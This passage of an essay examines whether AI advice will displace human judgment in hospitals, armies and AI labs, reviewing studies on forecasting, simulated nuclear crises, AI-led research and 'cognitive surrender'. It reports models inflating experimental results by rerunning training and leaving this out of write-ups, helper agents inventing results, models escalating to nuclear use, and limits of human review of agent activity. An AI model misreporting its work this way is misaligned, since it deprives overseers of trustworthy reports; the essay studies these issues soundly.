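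His historical case is Taylorism, the early twentieth-century practice of breaking skilled work into simple steps that managers designed and workers followed. Employers typically took away workers' agency first and brought in machines afterwards. A hospital could do the same to a ward manager who decides which patients can go home. If it replaces her decision with a checklist, software can take over without learning to do what she did, because the job is now only to fill in the checklist.

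AI appears to interpret situations, but Fernandez Macias calls its agency simulated, because a system with real agency could refuse and resist as human workers can. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) also deny that current systems have genuine agency, partly because these systems work within objectives that somebody else has programmed.

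The ability to refuse work seems an odd test of whether a machine can do a job, since employers rarely hire people for that ability. Fernandez Macias claims that AI can't fully replace human labour and keep its productive value. But employers may accept losing some of that value if the replacement is cheap enough, as they did under Taylorism. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, dispute the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual. If a hospital's staff and software interpret its figures together, showing that the software has no agency alone doesn't tell us how much of the interpretation the staff still do.

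Fernandez Macias concedes that a "dystopian" arrangement is conceivable, in which a few people hold all the agency and operational systems do the rest. Such an arrangement would displace the ward manager. It is closer to the concentration of power that Davidson fears than to the loss of control by all humans that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a few people would still set the goals.

### Would a machine have sided with Galileo?

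In *Theory Is All You Need*, the management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that people reason forward from theories about causes, while AI predicts from past data. They imagine a large language model in 1633, trained on everything people had written by then. Most of those texts put the Earth at the centre of the cosmos, and Ptolemy's system predicted the planets' movements remarkably well. They think the model would have called Galileo's view delusional, because it could only reflect the claims most common in its texts. They think it would have been more favourable to astrology, which the eminent astronomer Tycho Brahe had defended in popular writings.

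Felin and Holweg's longest example is flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly, and concluded that humans never would. The evidence supported him, since people had tried and failed for centuries. The Wright brothers believed in flight anyway and divided it into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering, so they knew what experiments to run. Felin and Holweg call a belief that runs ahead of the evidence a "data-belief asymmetry", and they think new knowledge depends on it. Strategy often depends on it too. A hospital that has never shared night staff between wards has no data on whether sharing works, and will get some only if somebody believes in the idea enough to try it.

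AI has since disproved Felin and Holweg's further claim that an LLM can't solve new problems and doesn't reason. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for years. Nobody had written these results down, so a system that only repeated the most common claims in its training data could not have found them.

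Felin and Holweg had allowed in a footnote that future AI might reproduce the kind of reasoning they thought unique to humans. A narrower version of their argument survives. They regard formulating a problem as a higher ability than solving one, and proofs of old conjectures are only weak evidence that AI can formulate problems. Mathematicians had already stated those conjectures and decided that they were worth proving, and anyone with enough training can check a proof line by line. The Wright brothers, by contrast, had to work out which problems to solve and then build something to find out if they were right.

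Even if people keep an advantage here, institutions may not use it much. We remember the Wright brothers because they were right, and forget most of the people who defied the evidence and were wrong. A hospital board that backed every confident contrarian would do badly, so a board may sensibly follow the forecast nearly every time, including the one time in fifty when the contrarian is right. Society needs some people who hold out against the data, but each institution has a reason to leave that to others.

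### Having something at stake

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith gives a reason that depends less on which tasks machines can perform. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes reckoning, the kind of calculation computers are very good at, from judgment, which requires commitment to the world. People with judgment care whether their picture of the world is true, and they take responsibility for how they act on it. A system that cares about nothing can reckon extremely well and still lack judgment. Vaughn Tan, who writes about strategy and uncertainty, makes a related argument about what he calls meaning-making, or deciding what things are worth, such as whether a project is worth doing at all. He thinks this work belongs to people.

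In the lecture *What Are Universities For When AI Can Think?*, Cappelen (2026) argues that human judgment would remain central however capable AI became. An AI can give advice, including advice about when to trust advice, but the advice becomes a belief, a commitment or an action only when somebody takes it up. Cappelen calls the place where this happens the "final node" and argues that it has to be a person. No expert can settle for someone else whether rakfisk, a Norwegian dish of fermented trout, is delicious. There may be a true answer to what justice requires, but thousands of years of argument haven't produced a reliable way to find it, and an AI that learns from those arguments will reflect the same disagreement.

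This seems right about belief, since nobody can believe something on another person's behalf, but it is less convincing about action. An LLM-based agent with access to the council's alert system could order an evacuation without anybody taking up its recommendation first. Even when a person is at the final node, they may do very little. The hospital board that approved a closure in four minutes took up the advice, in Cappelen's sense, just as the slower board did. He would presumably think less of the quicker board, since he also says that a life of "borrowed endorsements" is not yet one's own. Like Weizenbaum's, that is a view about how people should use AI, and people may not follow it.

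None of this stops people from acting on what a machine produces, and neither does Robinson's objection that AI only simulates thinking. The displacement argument doesn't depend on the machine understanding anything. M.L.R. Smith, who writes on strategy, sets the question of machine understanding aside for much the same reason.

Whether an AI understands what it recommends could still matter indirectly. If having no stake in the world makes its advice visibly worse, people will stop taking it, so Cantwell Smith's distinction might turn into a prediction about the quality of advice. In strategy, where results take years to arrive, people could be slow to notice. The AI's understanding also affects how much people would lose by deferring to it. A hospital that followed a machine with real judgment would at least be acting on somebody's considered view of what its patients need. If Cantwell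 Smith and Tan are right, a hospital that merely approved its software's proposals could end up with goals that nobody had ever thought about.

### Leaders have always had advisers

One objection is that it shouldn't matter if an adviser is a machine, since presidents already read summaries, generals depend on their staffs, and hospital boards vote on papers that other people wrote. Cappelen states this objection forcefully before giving his own view. Nobody has ever reasoned alone, he says, and nobody expects citizens to rerun vaccine trials or inspect bridges. People who insist on judging medical questions for themselves often do worse than those who defer to experts, and sometimes they harm others. On this view, a board that can listen to human experts and still be in charge should also be able to do so with a better machine expert.

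Boards can adopt reasons that others give them. But a human staff also protects leaders from bad advice in several ways that nobody designed, and an AI adviser may not provide the same protection.

One reason is that different leaders have different advisers. Suppose ten hospitals each have an adviser who misses a serious problem 10% of the time. If the advisers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. Now suppose the hospitals all switch to the same AI model, which misses the problem only 5% of the time. Each hospital has sensibly halved its own risk, but one time in twenty all ten now miss the problem together, and no hospital is doing anything different that might alert the others. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of such an "algorithmic monoculture" in military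 command, where shared models reduce the variety of thinking that lets people notice what the models miss.

The ten-billion figure overstates how much human advisers differ, because they went to the same universities and read the same journals. Hospitals could also get different answers from one model if they gave it different information. Even so, human advisers who share most of their training are less alike than copies of a single program.

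A large staff also contains people who disagree. If twelve people work on a bad plan and each has a 20% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8¹² = 93%. If AI does most of the work and only two people remain, it falls to 36%. People often keep quiet because their colleagues do, so the first number is probably too high. A board can ask its AI system to argue against the plan, and the system may make a better case than any of the twelve would have. But a board member has to think of asking, while an angry head nurse will object without being asked.

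A human adviser stakes her reputation on her recommendations, and if her conscience won't allow one, she can refuse to sign it, resign or go to the press. An AI system has no career to protect. This has some benefit, since career concerns have long led advisers to flatter their superiors, but companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward flattery too. A law that made suppliers liable for bad advice would give them something to lose, but a company's fear of a fine is a poor substitute for a person, such as a doctor, who refuses to sign a plan.

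AI could also produce proposals faster than people can review them. A human staff might bring a board four proposals a month, which allows thirty minutes for each in a two-hour monthly meeting. If AI lets the same staff bring forty, each gets three minutes. The board could have the AI compare all forty and present only the best four, but the AI would then be deciding which proposals the board considers.

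Deferring to AI may do the most harm over a whole career. In an essay summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), law professor Thomas A. Smith considers a machine whose advice is reliably better than the decision maker's own judgment. Deferring to it is often rational each time. But institutions tend to demand a justification only from those who depart from the recommendation, and years of sound deference may erode the abilities that human control depends on. Kant blamed this kind of dependence on a lack of courage, but Smith thinks that diagnosis doesn't fit because each decision that led to the dependence was correct.

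Relying on human advisers can also make a leader lazy, but leaders have usually been advisers first. A general who now reads other people's plans once spent years drafting plans and having senior officers criticize them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that a commander's intuition develops through that sort of practice. If AI drafts the plans, future generals may never get it.

### Slow adoption

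Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to be very important but doubt that institutions will change quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They think a model's test results are a poor guide to how soon a hospital will rely on it.

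Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people's work to change rather than disappear. When machines took over manual labour, many workers moved to operating and monitoring them. As AI takes over mental tasks, they predict that more and more jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control. They think businesses will often want this control out of self-interest, because badly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. This contradicts the premise that competition penalises human oversight, and it is probably right wherever the mistakes are frequent and the company pays for them.

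Supervision can involve very little human judgment, however. Suppose ten officials decide 100 benefit claims a day, with about 45 minutes for each claim. With AI, the same ten supervise 5,000 claims, with 54 seconds for each. If they read only the 2% that the system flags as difficult, they would again have 45 minutes per claim, but the system would select which claims a person considers. Checking a random sample of the rest would help them find out whether it flags the right ones. All ten would still have jobs controlling AI, much as Narayanan and Kapoor predict, but how much of the judgment remained theirs would depend on who had set the rules for flagging.

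In a follow-up essay in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that by "normal" they did not mean unimportant or predictable. Later that year they published a joint article with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes AI progress running out of human control within a few years. The two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a system that could do almost any mental work, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. So while slow adoption gives people time to keep their skills and set up independent sources of advice, it is no reason to think human judgment would stay central however good the AI became.

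### Can strategic judgment stay human?

NATO already uses AI to support command decisions, though armies ought to be among the slow adopters. In *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory in Canberra, notes that NATO announced in August 2026 that its Maven Smart System was fully operational. Some 550 people had used it at one NATO training centre. He thinks AI differs from earlier military technology because it affects the thinking behind a strategy, including how people understand their purposes and which alternatives they consider.

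Smith defines strategy as calculating how means relate to ends, in pursuit of political goals, when the future is uncertain and others react. This definition does not require a human to do the calculating. Smith then distinguishes judgment from intelligence, the ability to gather and organise information and reason from it, and argues that judgment becomes more important as intelligence becomes abundant. Agrawal and colleagues make a similar point with their example of bread and butter, but they start by assuming that only humans can judge, while Smith leaves open whether AI can only assist strategic judgment or might one day exercise it.

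He divides the problem between two essays. In the first, published on 3 December 2026, he asks whether strategic judgment can remain exclusively human. The planned second essay is about what would happen to dependence, authority and responsibility if AI became capable of such judgment. Dependence could come before the capability. A headquarters can start relying on a system's assessments because they are quick and usually reasonable, years before a war shows whether its judgment is good.

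## How good is AI now at interpreting evidence and making strategy?

The displacement argument depends on AI explaining events and proposing plans well enough for people to follow its advice. This is hard to test, because a strategy can take years to succeed or fail, and luck affects the result. Researchers have instead used quicker tests, including ones based on business plans, small shops, forecasting questions, games and AI research. AI research comes closest to a strategist's full job, because a researcher reads the evidence, decides what to try next and finds out whether it worked.

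AI is currently much better at solving problems it is given than at choosing which problems to solve, and its reports of what it found are accurate in some settings and misleading in others. If a hospital board uses AI to find the cheapest way to close a ward, somebody still has to work out whether closing a ward is the right problem to solve, and the board has to be able to believe the AI's account of what it found.

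### Business plans and small shops

By 2024, language models could write a business plan that looked about as good as a founder's. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) compared AI-written strategies with those of entrepreneurs at a start-up accelerator, and AI ratings with those of investors in a start-up competition. The models roughly matched people at both tasks. But nobody founded the companies that the models had planned, so the study didn't test whether the plans would work. Investors also often back companies that fail, so matching their ratings is a modest standard.

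In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with suppliers. It was good at tracking down unusual products, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, let customers talk it into discounts and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15. In a second phase later that year, newer models mostly made a profit, though customers could still talk them into bad ideas. The results improved partly because people gave Claude better tools and made it check prices and delivery times before it promised anything.

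No human shopkeeper ran the same shop for comparison, and many of the customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed tricking the AI. The trial also tested daily management more than strategy, because Anthropic had already decided to open a shop.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested work closer to analysis. They gave AI models tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and marked the results by the standards they expect of people. The tasks included designing graphics and planning research projects. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In an earlier trial, one of their colleagues tried to hand over his work to AI, and it failed every task.

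This is rapid improvement, but a score of 65% doesn't mean Epoch could use 65% of the work. A research plan might meet most of the marking criteria and still address a question that isn't worth answering.

### Forecasting

Forecasts are easier to score than plans. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

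In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a test called ForecastBench, reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. Ignoring the institute's adjustment for question difficulty, that gap is roughly the difference between assigning a probability of 72% and one of 68% to every outcome that happened. The institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025, so the best current models may well match or beat superforecasters.

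A model that beat every superforecaster would not necessarily be a good strategist. ForecastBench gives models the questions to answer, but a hospital planning its strategy has to work out which questions to ask. Strategists also need a forecast for each of their options, and they can later check only the forecast for the option they chose.

### Games and simulated nuclear crises

AI is improving quickly at strategy games. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. However, the game's rules stay the same from one run to the next, and its opponents follow programmed patterns, whereas an opponent in a real conflict tries to work out what you expect and then does something else.

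In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other side's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They moved simultaneously, and the possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a side's chosen action with a more extreme one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

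At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level, counting both sides when a model played itself.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
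| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but twice chose a severe action that an accident then escalated to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of actions.

Deadlines changed the results. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games that had no deadline and won six of the eight that had one. It used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but rarely in the others. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it look too cautious.

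The models were often good at predicting their opponents' moves. In open-ended games, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that goes up to 1,000. But the models could notice a danger and then leave it out of their conclusions. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, then predicted a milder move than GPT-5.2 made. In another, Claude was close to total victory on the second-last turn and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve, but GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

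These games are fairly weak evidence about what AI would advise in a real crisis. No humans played, so we can't tell whether people in the same position would have been more careful. Payne compares the models with history, in which no country has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers, but real leaders, unlike the models, had cities to lose. The scenarios also encouraged risk. In some, the model playing a rising power read that its opportunity might not come again, and every game ended with a winner, so a side that compromised could expect to lose. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario, because no scenario was run both with and without one.

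In a US–China scenario that Lamparth and colleagues ran in 2024, older language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, according to Payne's summary. The three models in Payne's own games are also well behind the best ones available now. As he notes, nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and the decision-support systems that armies already use have narrower jobs. For AI advisers, the main lesson is that a model's caution in one setting is weak evidence of how it will behave when somebody adds a deadline.

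### How much AI research does AI lead?

AI companies have more reason than almost anyone to let AI interpret evidence and plan, and they understand the systems best. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

The method builds on work by Epoch AI, which divided the research of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far AI can automate it. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. At level 5, it needs no person. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, explains how Anthropic applied the scale. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other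 documents of July 2026, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and Claude, but none of it was fully autonomous.

So the estimate depends heavily on Claude's judgment of Claude, although Anthropic used a separate grader and real records. It also measures who did the work, not how good the work was or who decided it needed doing. If a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run failed, and Claude does everything else, that probably counts as work that Claude led, even though the researcher decided that the failure was worth investigating.

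In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had access to internal data and interviewed staff. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, mostly by helping researchers. It judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

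Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the findings as a sign that AI might be able to improve itself without people within a year if the trend continued. The findings are also consistent with people continuing to choose the direction of research while AI doubles its pace. To tell which is closer to the truth, we need to know which parts of research AI can do.

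### Solving a problem that somebody has set

When a program can measure success at a task, AI agents sometimes beat experts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples, including agents that outdid people at speeding up the training of small language models. On such tasks, an agent can try hundreds of changes and keep whatever improves the score. AI's recent mathematical proofs also solved problems set in advance, though much harder ones.

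AI does worse when it has to devise a new experimental method to reach a measurable goal. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI built around a training technique that people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch gave 3,000 hours of GPU time to each of two models that had never seen the technique, cut them off from the internet and asked for a new technique that would beat a strong existing one. It then compared their improvement with the human technique's.

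On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human gain, apparently by copying older methods. But its technique slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Two newer models had probably seen the human paper in their training data, but neither matched the original technique. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding it, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

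Epoch set a demanding standard, though, because it compared the models with a human idea that had worked, and most ideas for improving AI training don't. A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same problem and the same 3,000 GPU-hours, and some of them would surely fail to reach 15%. Epoch's test also covers only one invention so far. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues mention, which may partly explain its poor result.

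### Choosing what to try next

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI more freedom and less help. They obtained the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model is used to. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

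The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' initial ideas were also good, and resembled the authors' own early approaches.

Both agents ran into trouble when an idea seemed not to work. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, got disappointing results and switched to safer ones. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent discarded six approaches in its first fourteen hours and eventually argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few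 failed attempts. Neither agent started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections that the human experts later made. But the agents treated the fatal objections much like the minor ones, adding caveats and claiming less. Gemini made a similar mistake in the nuclear game, where it identified the problem but carried on as before. This is a serious weakness in a strategist. For example, if a hospital's plan to cut waiting times is failing because it rests on a wrong explanation, wording the plan more carefully won't help.

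There are reasons to discount the study. The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading and had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kapoor and Narayanan, who think of AI as a normal technology, helped lead the work, and the team disclosed that some of its core members doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent. To check whether the choice of model mattered, the team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made most of the same mistakes but spent its whole budget in just over two days instead of leaving it unused. The team has not yet tested the strongest models in this way.

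Anthropic's figures are more encouraging. *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its models. One of Anthropic's internal experiments took difficult moments from real research sessions and tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher had. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

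That is a big rise in five months. But picking the next step is a smaller decision than picking the project, and a researcher had already decided what each session was for. Errors can also add up. If a project needed ten such choices in a row, Claude got each one right 64% of the time and any mistake made the project fail, the project would succeed about 1% of the time (0.64¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). Real projects can recover from mistakes, because researchers notice wrong turns and go back. The ability to go back is therefore very valuable, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at it.

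Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more people knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. These results don't show that Claude would have planned badly, since people may prefer to plan for themselves or may never have thought of asking. They do suggest that, at least until April 2026, people who got a lot of work out of AI usually still decided what the work was for.

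### Reporting what it found

An AI that plans well is still dangerous if people can't trust its reports, and the two research studies disagree on whether they can. In Epoch's test, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 inflated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would make their methods look better than they were. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely.

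This misleads a reader. If luck alone moves a method's score with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average, so a change that does nothing can look like a discovery. Both models also exaggerated how new their methods were, and Astra later did something similar. It had searched the code it was given for the name of the human technique, but its write-up did not mention that technique or any other earlier work it had used.

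Kirgis and colleagues looked for the same behaviour but found no significant sign of it. Their agents started with exciting claims and abandoned them when the experiments failed. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught every case before the final draft.

The choice of model can't fully explain the difference, because both studies used GPT-5.6 Sol. It inflated its score in Epoch's study, but in the study by Kirgis and colleagues it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported that they had failed. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Epoch asked for a higher score, which a model can get by luck if it tries often enough, whereas Kirgis and colleagues asked for a good paper, which can include an honest negative result. If this is right, a hospital that tells its software to find £2 million in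 savings is more likely to get an inflated answer than one that asks whether those savings exist.

An AI agent can report its data accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. The agent that declared its detector impossible reported its experiments truthfully but misinterpreted them. A reader who checked only the numbers would have found no errors.

In both studies, experts caught the problems because they had the agents' complete records and plenty of time. Owen and Bye point out that having to check everything an AI reports removes much of the benefit of using it. Checking everything by hand also quickly becomes impossible. At Anthropic, according to IT之家, software flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and human reviewers see around 50 of them. That system looks for dangerous behaviour rather than poor reasoning, but a company with as many agents would have a similar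 volume to review if it wanted people to check their conclusions. Most boards would have less information than the experts did, since they would see only the finished report.

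## Do people who keep the final say still judge for themselves?

Engineers met this problem decades ago in chemical plants and aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described industrial processes that a computer runs and a person supervises. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching for faults and taking over when something goes wrong.

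Taking over is the hardest part of the job, and automation removes the practice that made people good at it. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching screens may be a beginner again. She has to act when the plant is behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual, and she has little feel for what it has been doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get that feel. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the next generation of supervisors, unlike the first, would never have run the plant themselves.

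Checking the computer's work is also hard. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep paying attention to a display on which little happens, and people who have to write readings in a log can copy down the numbers without noticing them. If the company bought the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, she also has little basis for overruling it. Bainbridge called monitoring the computer "an impossible task". Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they hardly ever get to practise.

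A plant at least has alarms. If hospital software wrongly attributes a half-empty ward to low demand, nothing starts to flash.

### Cognitive surrender

Bainbridge was reasoning from earlier studies of attention and skill. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) directly tested what people do with an AI's answers. They ran three experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance, in which 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at puzzles from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question in the test has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people immediately think it costs 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20.

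Participants with AI could open a chatbot beside each puzzle and were free to ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with AI solved 71.0% when the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. These figures include the nearly half of puzzles for which people never opened the chat. When they opened it, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. People with AI were also more confident than people without it (77% against 65%), and those who had faced more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

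Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. An older term, "automation bias", means following a machine's output despite available evidence against it. Automation bias always involves a mistake or the risk of one, but people can surrender to a correct answer.

The figure of four in five somewhat overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first, and people without AI got more than half the puzzles wrong, so some of those who gave that answer would have made the same mistake alone. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Shaw and Nave also inferred surrender from people's answers, so someone who studied the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as having surrendered.

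But the chatbot's answer was chosen at random, so the 40-point gap between its right and wrong answers must have come from the chatbot. On many puzzles, participants would have submitted a different answer if the chatbot had given them a different one, even though they always had the final say.

### Deadlines, money and feedback

In the second experiment, half of the participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. This deadline lowered accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the deadline, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Institutions under time pressure therefore have the most to gain from accurate AI, but are also very vulnerable to its mistakes.

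In the third experiment, half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of the right advice, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Because Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, they couldn't tell which mattered more.

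Even these participants did much worse when the chatbot gave wrong advice, solving 45.5% of puzzles compared with 64.2% on their own.

When the three experiments were combined, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes. People who enjoy effortful thinking, or who did well on a short reasoning test, were less likely to. Trust was the most consistent predictor of the three traits, and in the second experiment it was the only one that clearly predicted whether people would follow the chatbot.

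### When deferring pays

It was often reasonable to follow the chatbot all the same. In Shaw and Nave's rounded figures, accuracy rose by 25 points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, having it makes no difference to average accuracy when

25*p* = 15(1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 15/40 = 37.5%, or about 36% with the unrounded figures. Any chatbot more reliable than that would have raised the average score. The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time, and people who had it scored roughly 5 points higher than people who didn't.

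The break-even point depends on how well people do alone, as the same calculation for the third experiment shows.

| Group | Accuracy alone | When AI was right | When AI was wrong | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

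An adviser had to be better to help people who were trying harder, and the same is presumably true of experts. These percentages also assume that people would treat a more reliable chatbot the same way. They would probably open it more often and check it less, which would increase both the gains and the losses.

Suppose a hospital manager gets 70% of staffing decisions right and finds that software gets 90% right. She would be foolish to ignore it. But if she signs whatever it recommends, however reasonably, she is no more making the decisions than the board that approved a closure in four minutes was. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw says that cognitive surrender can improve accuracy and speed but "shifts agency to AI".

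The manager can still make one decision for herself, which is whether to rely on the software at all. To make it, she needs to know the software's record and what its designers count as a good staffing decision, and she has to be willing to stop using it if either changes.

Average accuracy can also be misleading because it counts all mistakes equally. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time and, as before, raises people's accuracy by 25 points when it is right and lowers it by 15 when it is wrong. Overall, it raises accuracy by 25 × 0.95 − 15 × 0.05 = 23 points. But if mistakes in the cases the software gets wrong do more than about 32 times as much harm as mistakes in other cases, people would be better off without it (23.75/0.75 ≈ 32). Hospitals do face differences that large. Sending home a patient with sepsis does much more harm than keeping a healthy patient in overnight.

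### Saying "I don't know"

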